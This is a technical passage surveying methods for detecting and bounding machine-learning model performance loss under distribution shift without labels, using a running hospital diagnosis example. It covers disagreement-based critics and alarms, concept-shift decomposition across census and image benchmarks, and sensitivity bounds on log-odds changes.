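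Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker results for matched features. Any critic can be turned into a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones by labelling an input new when the critic and the model disagree. If there are equal numbers of old and new inputs, a critic with discrepancy Δ gives a classifier that is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, which is 60.5% for the hospital. Training that hides the difference between old and new inputs therefore prevents any critic from reaching a large discrepancy, even if the model's error is high.

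### Why the bound misses changed labels

The derivation uses one labelling function, y*, for both datasets, which excludes concept shift from the start. Suppose instead that the old labels follow y_S and the new ones follow y_T. The equation then has an extra term:

target error = source error + Δ(f, y_S) + [target error under y_T − target error under y_S]

The critic substitutes only for the middle term. The term in brackets is the extra error due to the change in labels, and the bound does not limit it.

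If the inputs have the same distribution in both datasets, any two classifiers disagree equally often on each. Every discrepancy is then zero, however flexible the critic. When the narrower disease definition raises the error at the hospital to 35%, the bound is 15% plus the sampling allowance, or 25.7%. With 100,000 patients in each group, the allowance shrinks to about one percentage point and the bound falls to 16.1%, even further below the true error.

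A bound may happen to hold when inputs and labels change together. In one of the earlier months with 760 signs, the error was 32%, below the bound of 36%. If only 250 of those 760 patients had been ill, the error would have been 53%, but the bound would still have been 36%.

### Training a stronger critic

A weak critic makes the bound look more reassuring than it should. Training a critic requires a loss function, a smooth score that an optimiser can reduce in small steps. Disagreement is a yes-or-no count that doesn't change smoothly, so researchers minimise a substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that two established substitutes can fail to produce the strongest critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data.

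The strongest possible critic disagrees with the model on every input that is more common in the target data than in the source data. One of the established losses, from an alarm described below, rewards the critic for spreading its probability over all the classes the model didn't choose. With ten classes, that reward is split among nine alternatives, so if the two datasets have equal weight, the critic still gives the model's choice the highest probability unless the input is more than nine times as common in the target data. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the threshold is 1.8 times. With either loss, the critic therefore agrees with the model on some inputs where the strongest critic would disagree.

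The replacement loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the class the model chose. It penalises only that probability, so the critic can divide the rest among the other classes in any way.

Marchant and colleagues also present a proof that minimising the new loss leads to the strongest critic for any number of classes, but this claim seems too strong. For an input 1.5 times as common in the target data, the new loss is lowest at p = 0.4. With three classes, the other two could then get a probability of 0.3 each, so the critic's top choice would still match the model's. The result would hold if the critic counted as disagreeing whenever p was below one half.

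The new loss works better in practice. It found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Marchant and colleagues then altered some of the target images to make the bound fail. The new loss beat both older ones in 87.5% of tests with no altered images and in every test with half of the images altered. With two classes all three losses are equivalent, so the new loss would make no difference for the hospital's yes-or-no model.

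A better loss doesn't make the assumption about the critic true. At small values of δ, the bound failed more often than its guarantee allows, with both the old loss and the new one. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but their check left out models with matched features, which the later experiments included.

### Alarms based on disagreement

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a test that also uses disagreement to trigger an alarm. An engineer trains up to five models, called critics, to stay accurate on the old data while disagreeing with the deployed model on a small batch of new inputs. During training, getting one more old case right counts for more than disagreeing on the entire new batch. The engineer repeats the process on unused batches of old data to learn how much disagreement is normal. An alarm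 goes off if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those batches.

The test needs very few cases. With ten tissue images from a new hospital, it detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best earlier method. On a dataset of heart patients with five levels of severity, Marchant and colleagues' loss function raised the test's AUC on batches of ten patients from 0.82 to 0.91.

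Ginsberg and colleagues prove that enough extra disagreement between models means the inputs have changed, but not that the model now makes more mistakes. When only the labels change, their alarm goes off in 5% of batches, its normal false-alarm rate.

The test also depends on which family of models the critics come from. If they could only be rules based on the sign, every critic would end up copying the hospital's model, because no other such rule matches it on the old records. The alarm would then not go off in any of the four months compared earlier, including the two in which the error exceeded 30%.

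### D3M

Training critics after deployment takes computing power and requires access to the old data, which privacy rules may prevent. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, which avoids both. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** An engineer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores for each input, so that one network can generate many plausible sets of predictions.
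2. **Calibrate.** From source data not used in training, the engineer draws 1,000 batches. For each batch, the software samples 5,000 sets of predictions, compares each with the network's average prediction and records the highest rate of disagreement.
3. **Deploy.** The software does the same for each batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

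After calibration, a hospital needs only the network and the list of recorded values.

The theory, set out in the paper's appendix, covers two-class problems and assumes that the labelling rule stays the same. Then, if the model's error is higher on target inputs than on source inputs, some accurate alternative must also disagree with the model more on target inputs, because the true labelling rule is such an alternative. An alarm based on disagreement is useful only if the reverse also holds, so that more disagreement means more error.

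To prove the reverse, that increased disagreement implies harm, the paper requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the error allowed on the source data, and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions give to any event. But disagreement between the two models is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. No real shift can meet the condition, so the proof leaves the question open.

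Nguyen and colleagues also analyse an ideal version of D3M that searches through every accurate alternative instead of sampling a few thousand. Its false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level when no accurate alternative disagrees more with the model on the new data. But if the alternatives can already disagree with the model as much on source inputs as on target inputs, the detection rate stays roughly as low as the false-alarm rate, however much data arrives. A more accurate deployed model makes this failure less likely.

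Three of the four datasets are benchmarks with known performance losses. The table compares D3M's detection rates with those of the better of two versions of the test by Ginsberg and colleagues, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases.

| Dataset | D3M | Ginsberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients, new hospitals | 38%, 25%, 69% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| Small photographs, re-collected | 40%, 45%, 74% | 35%, 56%, 92% |
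| Tissue images, new hospital | 89%, 93%, 99% | 97%, 100%, 100% |

With batches of 200, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets. Results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50.

The comparison favours D3M more than it appears to. D3M ran at a false-alarm level of 10%, while the tests in the other column ran at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated their runs until they had ten with a false-alarm rate below 10% on source data, and reported only those. They chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate, which a hospital could not do without examples of the harmful shift it hoped to detect.

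The fourth dataset is more useful because it includes a change that did little harm. It covers over 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicts who will die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on patients from before 2018 and followed it in half-year periods up to 2021. Performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods.

In a second experiment, they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added growing numbers of patients over 85, who died about ten times as often. The model's performance clearly dropped. D3M detected the change about as well as the strongest alternatives, but the shift in age was an obvious change in the inputs. None of the experiments changed the labels while keeping the inputs the same, which D3M cannot detect.

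### A second model in place of labels

A second model's answers can also serve as approximate labels. Training the second model on different data should make it less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. FRAP, an estimator by Li, Zhao and colleagues, uses CLIP this way.

CLIP's raw scores are nearly equal across classes, so FRAP first rescales them until they are about as spread out as the deployed model's probabilities. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model, and uses the result as a provisional label. FRAP scores how well the deployed model's prediction matches this label, then applies a threshold as ATC does.

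Using CLIP's own answers as labels missed by 10.3 points on average, compared with 6.5 for the full method, so the combination helps, though how much depends on the task. On one re-collected set of small photographs, FRAP missed by 2.1 points and the best existing estimator by 7.0. On handwritten digits, FRAP missed by 12.4 points and the simple difference of confidences by 2.0. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that FRAP's success depends on the strengths and limits of the general model. They assume covariate shift throughout.

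A hospital choosing between several models may need only a ranking. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six image models by how well they would detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from a new institution. They adapted a method called SUDO, which works as follows for each candidate:

1. Sort the new X-rays by the candidate's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into groups.
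2. Temporarily label everyone in a group "healthy", add an equal number of confirmed pneumonia cases from the source data, and train a small classifier to separate the two.
3. Label the same group "pneumonia" instead, add confirmed healthy cases, and train another small classifier.
4. Test both classifiers on labelled source cases that neither has used.

If nearly everyone in the group is healthy, the first classifier learns a real distinction and does much better than the second. If the group is mixed, both do about equally well. A candidate that separates ill from healthy patients produces large differences between the two classifiers' performance, especially where its predictions are highest or lowest, and so gets a high score.

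For models with a small classifier trained on source labels, SUDO's ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking for each of the three source datasets. With six models, that means one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. The much simpler method of ranking models by their performance on source data gave correlations of 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943. SUDO's advantage was clearer with few labelled test cases. With 100 cases from one source, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for the simpler method.

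These results cover one disease and one target institution. Larrea and colleagues also selected target images so that pneumonia was as common as in the source data, which required the target labels. They say the method does not depend on this step. Even with a perfect ranking, the hospital would not know whether the best model was good enough to use.

### Mistakes that both models make

Suppose the hospital's model and a second model each misdiagnosed 15% of past patients and disagreed on 10%. By the formula at the start, there were another 10% whom both models misdiagnosed. A new guideline then reclassifies 20% of patients from ill to healthy, and both models had correctly called all of them ill.

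| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the hospital's model | 15% | 35% |
| Error of the second model | 15% | 35% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 30% |
| Disagreement | 10% | 10% |

Each mistake that both models make adds two to the sum of their errors, but the formula subtracts those two, so the number of shared mistakes does not affect disagreement.

Models can agree on a wrong answer even when the class definitions haven't changed. Two models trained on the same records may both rely on a mark left by an old scanner, and a badly exposed image can mislead both in the same way. Adding more models helps only if some of them don't share the weakness. A general model such as CLIP was trained on different data, but it has no more information about a hospital's new guideline than the deployed model. Staff could rewrite the class descriptions that CLIP compares with each image,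 but only if they knew the definition had changed.

If three models make the same mistakes and agree on nearly every patient, the calculation that assumes independent errors will overestimate their accuracy, at close to 100% for all three. To find shared mistakes, somebody has to diagnose some of the patients on whom the models agree. Some methods for finding these mistakes combine a few human labels with a second model's answers.

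## How often concept shift occurs in real data

Once the diagnoses for a past month arrive, the hospital can check whether the relation between the sign and the disease changed. Researchers have made the same check on public datasets with complete labels, many of them US census records. When a model lost a lot of accuracy in these studies, concept shift was usually the main cause. Most of these losses occurred when researchers moved a model to another place, and there is much less evidence about models used in the same place over time.

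### Dividing a rise in error between its causes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare a model's error rate on each kind of input before and after a shift. If the model now makes more mistakes on the same kind of input, P(Y|X) must have changed. To combine these comparisons into one number, they average them over a shared distribution S, which gives each input x a share proportional to

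P(x) × Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

An input is common in S only if it is common in both the source and the target data. Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on input x in the source data and R_Q(x) its error rate on the same input in the target data. The rise in error is then the sum of three changes:

- from source inputs to shared inputs: average of R_P over S − average of R_P over P
- from the old relation to the new one: average of R_Q − R_P over S
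- from shared inputs to target inputs: average of R_Q over Q − average of R_Q over S

In the earlier month, when 760 patients had the sign and the error was 32%, 300 of those patients were healthy and 20 of the patients without the sign were ill.

| Patients | Old share | New share | Share in S | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 55% | 76% | 67% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
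| Sign absent | 45% | 24% | 33% | 11.1% | 8.3% |

Moving from the old mix of patients to the shared mix raises the error from 15.0% to 15.9%. Replacing the old error rates with the new ones raises it to 29.2%, and moving to the new mix raises it to 32.0%. Concept shift therefore accounts for 13.4 points of the 17-point increase, or 79%, and the change in inputs accounts for the other 3.6.

When there are many features, a team trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new, as in importance weighting. If the two samples are the same size, each old case gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case gets a weight proportional to the probability that it is old. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a few cases are less likely to dominate than in importance weighting. The calculation needs labels from both periods, so a team can use it to explain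 a past drop in performance but not to monitor the current month.

The result measures the harm to one model, which may differ from the size of the change in P(Y|X). In the earlier example, the relation changed for both groups of patients but the error stayed at 15%, so this method would estimate the effect of concept shift as zero.

The split also depends on the mix of patients used for the comparison. Concept shift would account for 10.5 of the 17 points if the old mix were used instead of S, and 15.5 if the new mix were used. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and found that their broad conclusions changed little. Even so, a statement such as "concept shift caused 79% of the loss" depends partly on convention.

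Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, instead average over the possible orders of the changes. They treat each distribution that may have changed as a player in a cooperative game and calculate its Shapley value, the measure used earlier for feature attributions. If the hospital's inputs change first, they add 1.5 points to the error and concept shift adds 15.5. If concept shift comes first, it adds 10.5 points and the inputs add 6.5. The averages are 13.0 points for concept shift and 4.0 for the inputs.

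This method can divide a loss among many causes, but it requires a known causal graph with every variable observed. The choice of graph affects the answer. If the disease causes the sign, the frequency of the disease can change, and so can the frequency of the sign among ill and healthy patients. For the same records, the method then attributes 0.6 points to the first change and 16.4 to the second. Zhang and colleagues point out that data alone generally cannot determine which graph is right.

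### Case studies with known causes

Cai and colleagues first tested their method on shifts they had built themselves, using a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They then applied it to a model that classifies land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

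| Shift | Due to inputs | Due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Employment: West Virginia to Maryland, education withheld | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Employment: people aged 25 or under to all ages | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Employment: too many people aged 25 or under to all ages | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Satellite images, training to match features | 1.7 | 5.3 |

For the move from West Virginia to Maryland, the researchers deliberately left education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with similar remaining features had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method correctly attributed most of the drop in performance to concept shift. Adding education and retraining the model on West Virginia data raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

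The second row needs more careful interpretation because the training data included no one over 25, so there was no old relation for older people to compare with the new one. The method counts the whole loss on people over 25 as a change in inputs, whatever the relation between their features and employment. More generally, it can understate concept shift among inputs that were rare in the source data, because the last of its three steps already uses the new error rates. At the hospital, that step added 2.8 points, of which only 0.6 would have occurred under the old relation.

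### Moving models between states

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to five datasets of census and traffic records. They usually trained a model in one state or city and tested it in others. When accuracy fell by more than 8 points between two places or years, concept shift caused over half of the drop in 87% of cases and over 60% of the drop in 70% of cases.

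These percentages are shares of pairs, so they don't measure how much of the total accuracy loss concept shift caused. For example, if concept shift caused 55% of the drop in every pair, it would cause over half of the drop in 100% of pairs but only 55% of the total loss. The table shows the size of the drop and the share due to concept shift for seven examples.

| Prediction task | Source to target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
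|---|---|---|---|
| High income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| High income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

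The researchers chose these examples to cover a wide range of concept shift, and they constructed the last one by resampling. The average of the final column would therefore be a poor measure of how common concept shift is.

The 87% figure is uncertain because Liu and colleagues report their numbers inconsistently. They give 169 as both the number of pairs with drops above 8 points and the number of all possible pairs in their seven settings. These cannot both be right, because the New York example is among those settings and lost only 6.4 points. Their introduction also gives the share of pairs as 80%, not 87%. With either figure, concept shift was the main cause of most large drops.

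The New York example is probably the most relevant to monitoring, since a deployed model usually stays in one place while time passes. Changes in inputs caused most of that drop. Liu and colleagues report that such changes were prominent only in comparisons over time, among the natural shifts they studied. This fits the good results of PAPE and similar estimators on census data one or two years old. But this evidence covers only a few years in one state, on a subject that changes slowly.

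A later study, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers many more places. For three census prediction tasks, they moved models from each of 51 places, including the US states, to each of the others, which gives 7,650 shifts. They conclude that the shifts consist mainly of concept shift, but they give no overall percentage. For each task, their charts show only the 500 pairs, out of 2,550, with the largest loss due to concept shift, so concept shift is bound to look important there. The shifts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they all draw on the same 51 places and three tasks.

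Concept shift also disrupted the linear relation between source and target accuracy that Baek and colleagues' method relies on. Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, each with up to 200 settings. Source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy in the constructed age example, which had no concept shift, but 19% when the source was California and the target was Puerto Rico.

### TableShift and the frequency of labels

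The accuracy losses reported in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) appear at first to come from changes in label frequency rather than concept shift. The paper tested 19 types of model on 15 prediction tasks. Baseline models lost between 1.25 points of accuracy (predicting income in a new region) and 34.49 points (predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly). The loss was larger where label frequencies had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7, but had no clear relation to the paper's measures of covariate shift and concept shift.

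Across the 15 tasks, the measures of covariate shift and concept shift had a correlation of 0.99, so they were poor at separating the two. Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that covariate shift, more than concept shift, drives the losses that label frequencies don't explain, but the data give little support for that because the measures are so closely correlated.

The results on label frequencies may be compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. Label shift nearly always changes P(Y|X), so the decomposition would count its effect as concept shift. Some of the 87% of pairs might therefore be cases that a label-shift method such as BBSE could handle without new labels. However, covariate shift can also change label frequencies, and neither paper shows how many pairs satisfy the label-shift assumption.

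Neither benchmark can show how often deployed models lose accuracy. Gardner and colleagues included a task only if good baseline models showed a statistically significant change in performance, and the headline figures from Liu and colleagues cover only large drops. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) notes that TableShift emphasises shifts between domains, such as regions or types of school, whereas a newer benchmark, TabReD, splits data by time because industrial data usually change over time.

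### Causes that nobody recorded

Many concept shifts in tabular data probably come from missing variables. In the earlier example, the error rose from 15% to 22.3% when more of the patients with the sign were young. Under the decomposition, concept shift accounts for 5.1 of the 7.3 extra points if the hospital records only the sign, but for none of them if it also records age. Because the rate of concept shift depends on which variables are recorded, no single rate applies to hospitals or lenders in general.

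Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, set out the possible effects of a hidden cause, U, whose distribution changes:

- If U affects the inputs, and the inputs alone determine the chance of each label, the result is covariate shift.
- If U affects the label, and the label alone determines the distribution of the inputs, the result is label shift.
- If U affects both directly, then P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once.

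In the last case, the joint distribution of inputs and labels for any given value of U stays the same. The hospital could therefore correct the estimate if it knew U for each patient, but it doesn't. A hidden cause can also affect the label without affecting the inputs. For example, if more patients have a genetic risk that leaves no trace on a scan, the result is concept shift alone.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated data from several environments. Within each environment the label rises with the input, but a model trained on the pooled data predicts that it falls, because a hidden cause differs between environments. Adding a recorded variable that depends on the hidden cause improved the predictions. They also report concept shift in all eight TableShift datasets they examined, but most of their estimates exceed the maximum possible for a yes-or-no label, so the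 estimates can't be used to judge how large the shifts were.

Liu and colleagues identified English proficiency as a plausible missing variable for Puerto Rico. English is the main language in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, and the relation between features and income differed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education, where language skills matter. The income dataset had no feature for English proficiency. When the researchers added one from the original census survey, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

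The same feature brought no significant improvement when the researchers moved the models to South Dakota. A variable that explains one shift may be irrelevant to the next, so a team can't rely on one good feature to handle every shift. The researchers also needed labels from Puerto Rico to find where the relation had changed and to confirm that the new feature helped.

### Why images are often different

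The assumption of no concept shift is more plausible in ordinary image recognition. People label a photograph by looking at it, and most would give a picture of a dog the same label in any country or year. Liu and colleagues argue that pixels usually contain most of the information needed for the label, so strong concept shift is unlikely unless the labels are very noisy. Zeng and colleagues likewise point to the consistency of careful human labels. A census record, by contrast, leaves out much of what determines a person's income.

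Both papers offer this as an explanation, but neither measured concept shift in images. Cai and colleagues did measure it in their satellite test. With ordinary training, the model lost over 7 points in total, but the effect of concept shift was −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.40. This result concerns the features inside the network, not the raw pixels. When they trained a network to make old and new images hard to tell apart, the loss due to changed inputs fell by 5.7 points, but the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels rose by 5.3. Training can therefore create concept shift in a network's features even if people would label the images as before.

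Medical images do not always fit the argument either. A label such as a biopsy result, or whether the patient falls ill within a year, depends partly on age, medical history and treatment, which the scan may not show. In this respect, the data are more like census data than photographs of dogs. If the label instead records what a radiologist sees on the scan, two radiologists with the same training should mostly agree, and the main danger is a new guideline that changes how they label scans.

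### A deployed model with an unexplained loss

Losses in deployed products are harder to explain because outsiders rarely have the data the developer used to measure performance. Cai and colleagues cite a model from Epic, a US hospital software supplier, that predicts sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). Hundreds of US hospitals use the model, and an outside evaluation found that it performed "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed.

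A gap between claimed and observed performance does not establish concept shift, though people who warn about concept shift sometimes have this kind of case in mind. The hospitals in the evaluation may have had patients who were harder to predict, which would be covariate shift. They may have defined or recorded sepsis differently, which would be concept shift. Staff who acted on warnings could have prevented some of the predicted cases. The vendor's figures may also have been too optimistic, which could explain the gap without any shift. Cai and colleagues do not attribute the loss to any of these causes. Distinguishing between them would require patient records and outcomes from both the vendor's source hospitals and the hospitals in the evaluation.

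A model's performance does not always drop when it is moved to a new hospital. Gardner and colleagues took a sepsis dataset of more than 60,000 patients from two hospitals and used one hospital as the source and the other as the target. Their tuned baseline models showed no drop in performance, so they split the data by length of stay instead and found a drop of 6 points. Someone who saw only the final benchmark would not know that the more obvious split, by hospital, had produced no drop.

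### From past shifts to the next batch

A team's own history is usually better evidence than a census benchmark, because it covers the same model, features and kind of label. But it cannot show that the next unlabelled batch is free of concept shift. Suppose the hospital obtains every diagnosis for 12 past months and finds no concept shift in any of them. Even if the months are independent and equally risky, the monthly chance of concept shift could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A new guideline or scanner would make the next month unlike the previous 12, and the limit might then be too low.

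A record of past concept shifts is more informative, because it shows that the assumption behind importance weighting and PAPE has already failed for this model. If concept shift occurred in two of the last 12 months, the hospital has good reason to distrust a label-free estimate, though it still can't tell from new scans whether concept shift has occurred again this month. Past shifts and studies repeated at several sites can also help a team judge how large a change in P(Y|X) to allow for.

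## Bounds on performance when concept shift is limited

If the hospital assumes no concept shift, it gets a single estimated error rate of 16.5% for the month with 760 signs, but if it allows any concept shift, every error rate from 0 to 100% remains possible. A team can instead assume that the relation between inputs and labels has changed by no more than a stated amount, and work out which error rates are possible within that limit. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. The range of possible error rates widens as the permitted change grows.

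### A cap on the change in log-odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. Of the 550 past patients with the sign, 450 were ill and 100 were healthy, so the odds of disease were 4.5. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, let the log-odds for each kind of patient change by an unknown amount δ(x), up to a limit γ. In the hospital's case this means

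logit Q(ill | x) = logit P(ill | x) + δ(x), with |δ(x)| ≤ γ

The limit γ is the sensitivity parameter. With γ = 0 there is no concept shift. With γ = 0.2 the new odds of disease can be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.22 times the old odds, and they can rise for some patients while falling for others. The same γ allows smaller changes in probability when the old probability was close to 0% or 100%. For example, a 50% chance of disease can rise to 55%, but a 99% chance can rise only to 99.2%.

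To find the highest error for γ = 0.1, the hospital takes the worst case for its model. Disease becomes less likely among patients with the sign and more likely among those without it. The old odds that the model was wrong were 100/450, or 0.222, when the sign was present and 50/400, or 0.125, when it was absent. Multiplying both by e^0.1, which is 1.105, gives 0.246 and 0.138. As probabilities these are 19.72% and 12.14%, so

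highest error = 0.76 × 0.1972 + 0.24 × 0.1214 = 0.179

In the best case, the hospital divides by 1.105 instead. The chances of a mistake fall to 16.74% and 10.16%, and

lowest error = 0.76 × 0.1674 + 0.24 × 0.1016 = 0.152

| γ | Odds can change by a factor of | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 10.7% | 24.5% |
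| 1 | 2.72 | 6.8% | 34.7% |

With γ = 0.1, the whole range is above the old error of 15%, so the model has got worse, but with γ = 0.2 it may have got better or worse. The bottom of the range falls to 15% when γ is about 0.11, which allows the odds to change by up to 12%. The covariate-shift estimate is 1.5 points above the old error, so a small concept shift can cancel the rise.

These bounds are sharp, meaning that every error rate in the range is the true one under some relation within the cap. Further analysis of the same data therefore cannot narrow the range.

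The table treats the old error rates as exact, but the hospital measured them on 1,000 patients. When γ = 0.1, the smallest possible rise is 0.16 points, with a standard error of about 0.45 points, so even then the hospital couldn't be confident that the error rate had risen.

Larger concept shifts require a much larger γ. The earlier months with 760 signs and errors of 8% and 32% require a γ of at least 0.95 and 1.08, respectively. A γ of 1.08 gives a range from 6% to 37%, which is too wide for most decisions. The narrower definition of the disease requires a γ of 1.69.

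Log-odds suit a yes-or-no label. For other outcomes, Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, cap the ratio between the new and old probability of each outcome. They study how to apply a trial's results to a different population. A cap on the change in the average outcome would be simpler, but they explain that it lets the rest of the distribution change in any way, which can make the worst-case bounds useless.

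### One shift for every patient

A stricter assumption is that the log-odds change by the same amount for everybody. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, use a model of this kind, called an exponential tilt:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) × e^(η q(y)) / (average of e^(η q(Y)) over source cases with input x)

Here q is an increasing function that the analyst chooses, and η is the sensitivity parameter. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For a yes-or-no label with q(y) = y, the tilt multiplies every patient's odds by e^η.

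The performance measure can be any average loss. Let g(x) be the chance of disease for input x in the source data, and let L(1) and L(0) be the model's loss on that patient if ill and if healthy. Then

target loss = average over target inputs of [L(1) × e^η × g(x) + L(0) × (1 − g(x))] / [e^η × g(x) + 1 − g(x)]

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this is the target error. For the hospital, the error is 14.9% when η = 0.2 and 18.5% when η = −0.2. This range is narrower than the 13.9% to 19.4% for γ = 0.2 because the effects of a single shift partly cancel. If disease becomes more likely for everyone, the model misses more ill patients but raises fewer false alarms.

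Label shift is one case of this tilt. The earlier label-shift calculation, which gave 800 ill patients out of 1,000, multiplied the odds of disease by four in both groups. That corresponds to η = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, for which the formula gives the same 12.0% error.

A single η is also practical because a team can choose it from the overall frequency of the label. Steingrimsson and colleagues search for the η at which the average predicted chance of the outcome in the target data equals an external estimate of its frequency. Suppose regional statistics suggest that between 60% and 70% of the hospital's new patients are ill. The corresponding values of η are −0.33 and 0.41, which put the target error between 20.0% and 13.6%.

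Most of that precision comes from the tilt's assumption that the log-odds changed by the same amount for patients with and without the sign. Without that assumption, the error in the earlier example could be anything from 5% to 95%, even though an insurer had told the hospital exactly how many patients were ill, because the count did not show which patients they were. The assumption would fail if a new scanner created false signs, because only patients with the sign would be affected.

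Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the method to the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, in which some patients agreed to have their treatment chosen at random and others declined. The source data came from 430 patients who declined randomisation and had surgery, and the target inputs came from 337 randomised patients who had surgery. They fitted a model of death within ten years on about half of the source data and used the other half to estimate the model's performance in the randomised group. They measured performance by Brier risk, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

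In the source group, 18.6% of patients had died within ten years. The researchers assumed that the rate in the target group was between half and double that (9.3% to 37.2%). This gave values of η from −0.95 to 1.25 and an estimated Brier risk of 0.11 to 0.27. A forecast of 18.6% for every patient would have a Brier risk of 0.15 if the death rate stayed the same and 0.27 if it doubled, so in the worst case considered, the model would do no better than a forecast that ignores the patient's characteristics.

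The researchers used the trial patients' characteristics but not their deaths, so the application illustrates the method without testing it. The method also needs an accurate model of the source data. The paper proves that its main estimator for yes-or-no outcomes approaches the right answer if the analyst has modelled g(x) correctly, even if the weights that compare source and target are wrong. Correct weights cannot make up for an error in g(x).

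### Comparing two models on the same patients

A hospital often has to decide whether to replace its current model with a new one. For this it needs only the difference between the two models' errors, and a limit on concept shift can bound that difference tightly enough to choose between them, even when both errors are uncertain.

Choi and colleagues study models that predict survival to a fixed date. A hospital comparing two models' predictions of five-year survival would normally have to wait five years for the outcomes. Choi and colleagues compare the Brier risks of the current model, which they call the reference, and the new one, which they call the candidate.

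Suppose the reference gives a group of patients an 80% chance of surviving and the candidate gives them 70%. In the source data, 70% of such patients survived. With γ = 0.2, the survival rate in the target data can range from 65.6% to 74.0%.

| Share who survive | Candidate's Brier risk | Reference's Brier risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.6% | 0.227 | 0.246 | −0.019 |
| 74.0% | 0.194 | 0.196 | −0.002 |

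The candidate is better at both ends and everywhere in between. Calculating a separate range of risk for each model and subtracting one from the other would obscure this. The candidate's lowest risk minus the reference's highest is −0.052, and the candidate's highest minus the reference's lowest is 0.032, so either model could seem better. But the −0.052 figure relies on contradictory assumptions, since it uses a survival rate of 74.0% for the candidate and 65.6% for the reference, even though the patients are the same.

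In general, let q₀ and q₁ be the two predictions for a patient and m the true chance of survival for patients with that pair of predictions. Expanding the squares gives

difference in Brier risk = average over target patients of [(q₁² − q₀²) − 2 × (q₁ − q₀) × m]

The unknown m appears once, multiplied by the difference between the predictions. To find the highest and lowest values, the analyst sets m to one end of its permitted range for each pair of predictions. If d is the width of that range, the two methods give intervals of width

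direct: average of 2 × |q₁ − q₀| × d

subtraction: average of (|1 − 2q₁| + |1 − 2q₀|) × d

In the example these are 0.2d and 1.0d, so subtraction makes the interval five times as wide. The direct interval is never wider than the one from subtraction. It is narrower whenever the two models' predictions fall on the same side of 50% for some patients whose survival is uncertain. For patients whose predictions fall on opposite sides, the two widths are equal. If the models are identical, the direct interval is exactly zero, but the interval from subtraction can still include differences in favour of either model.

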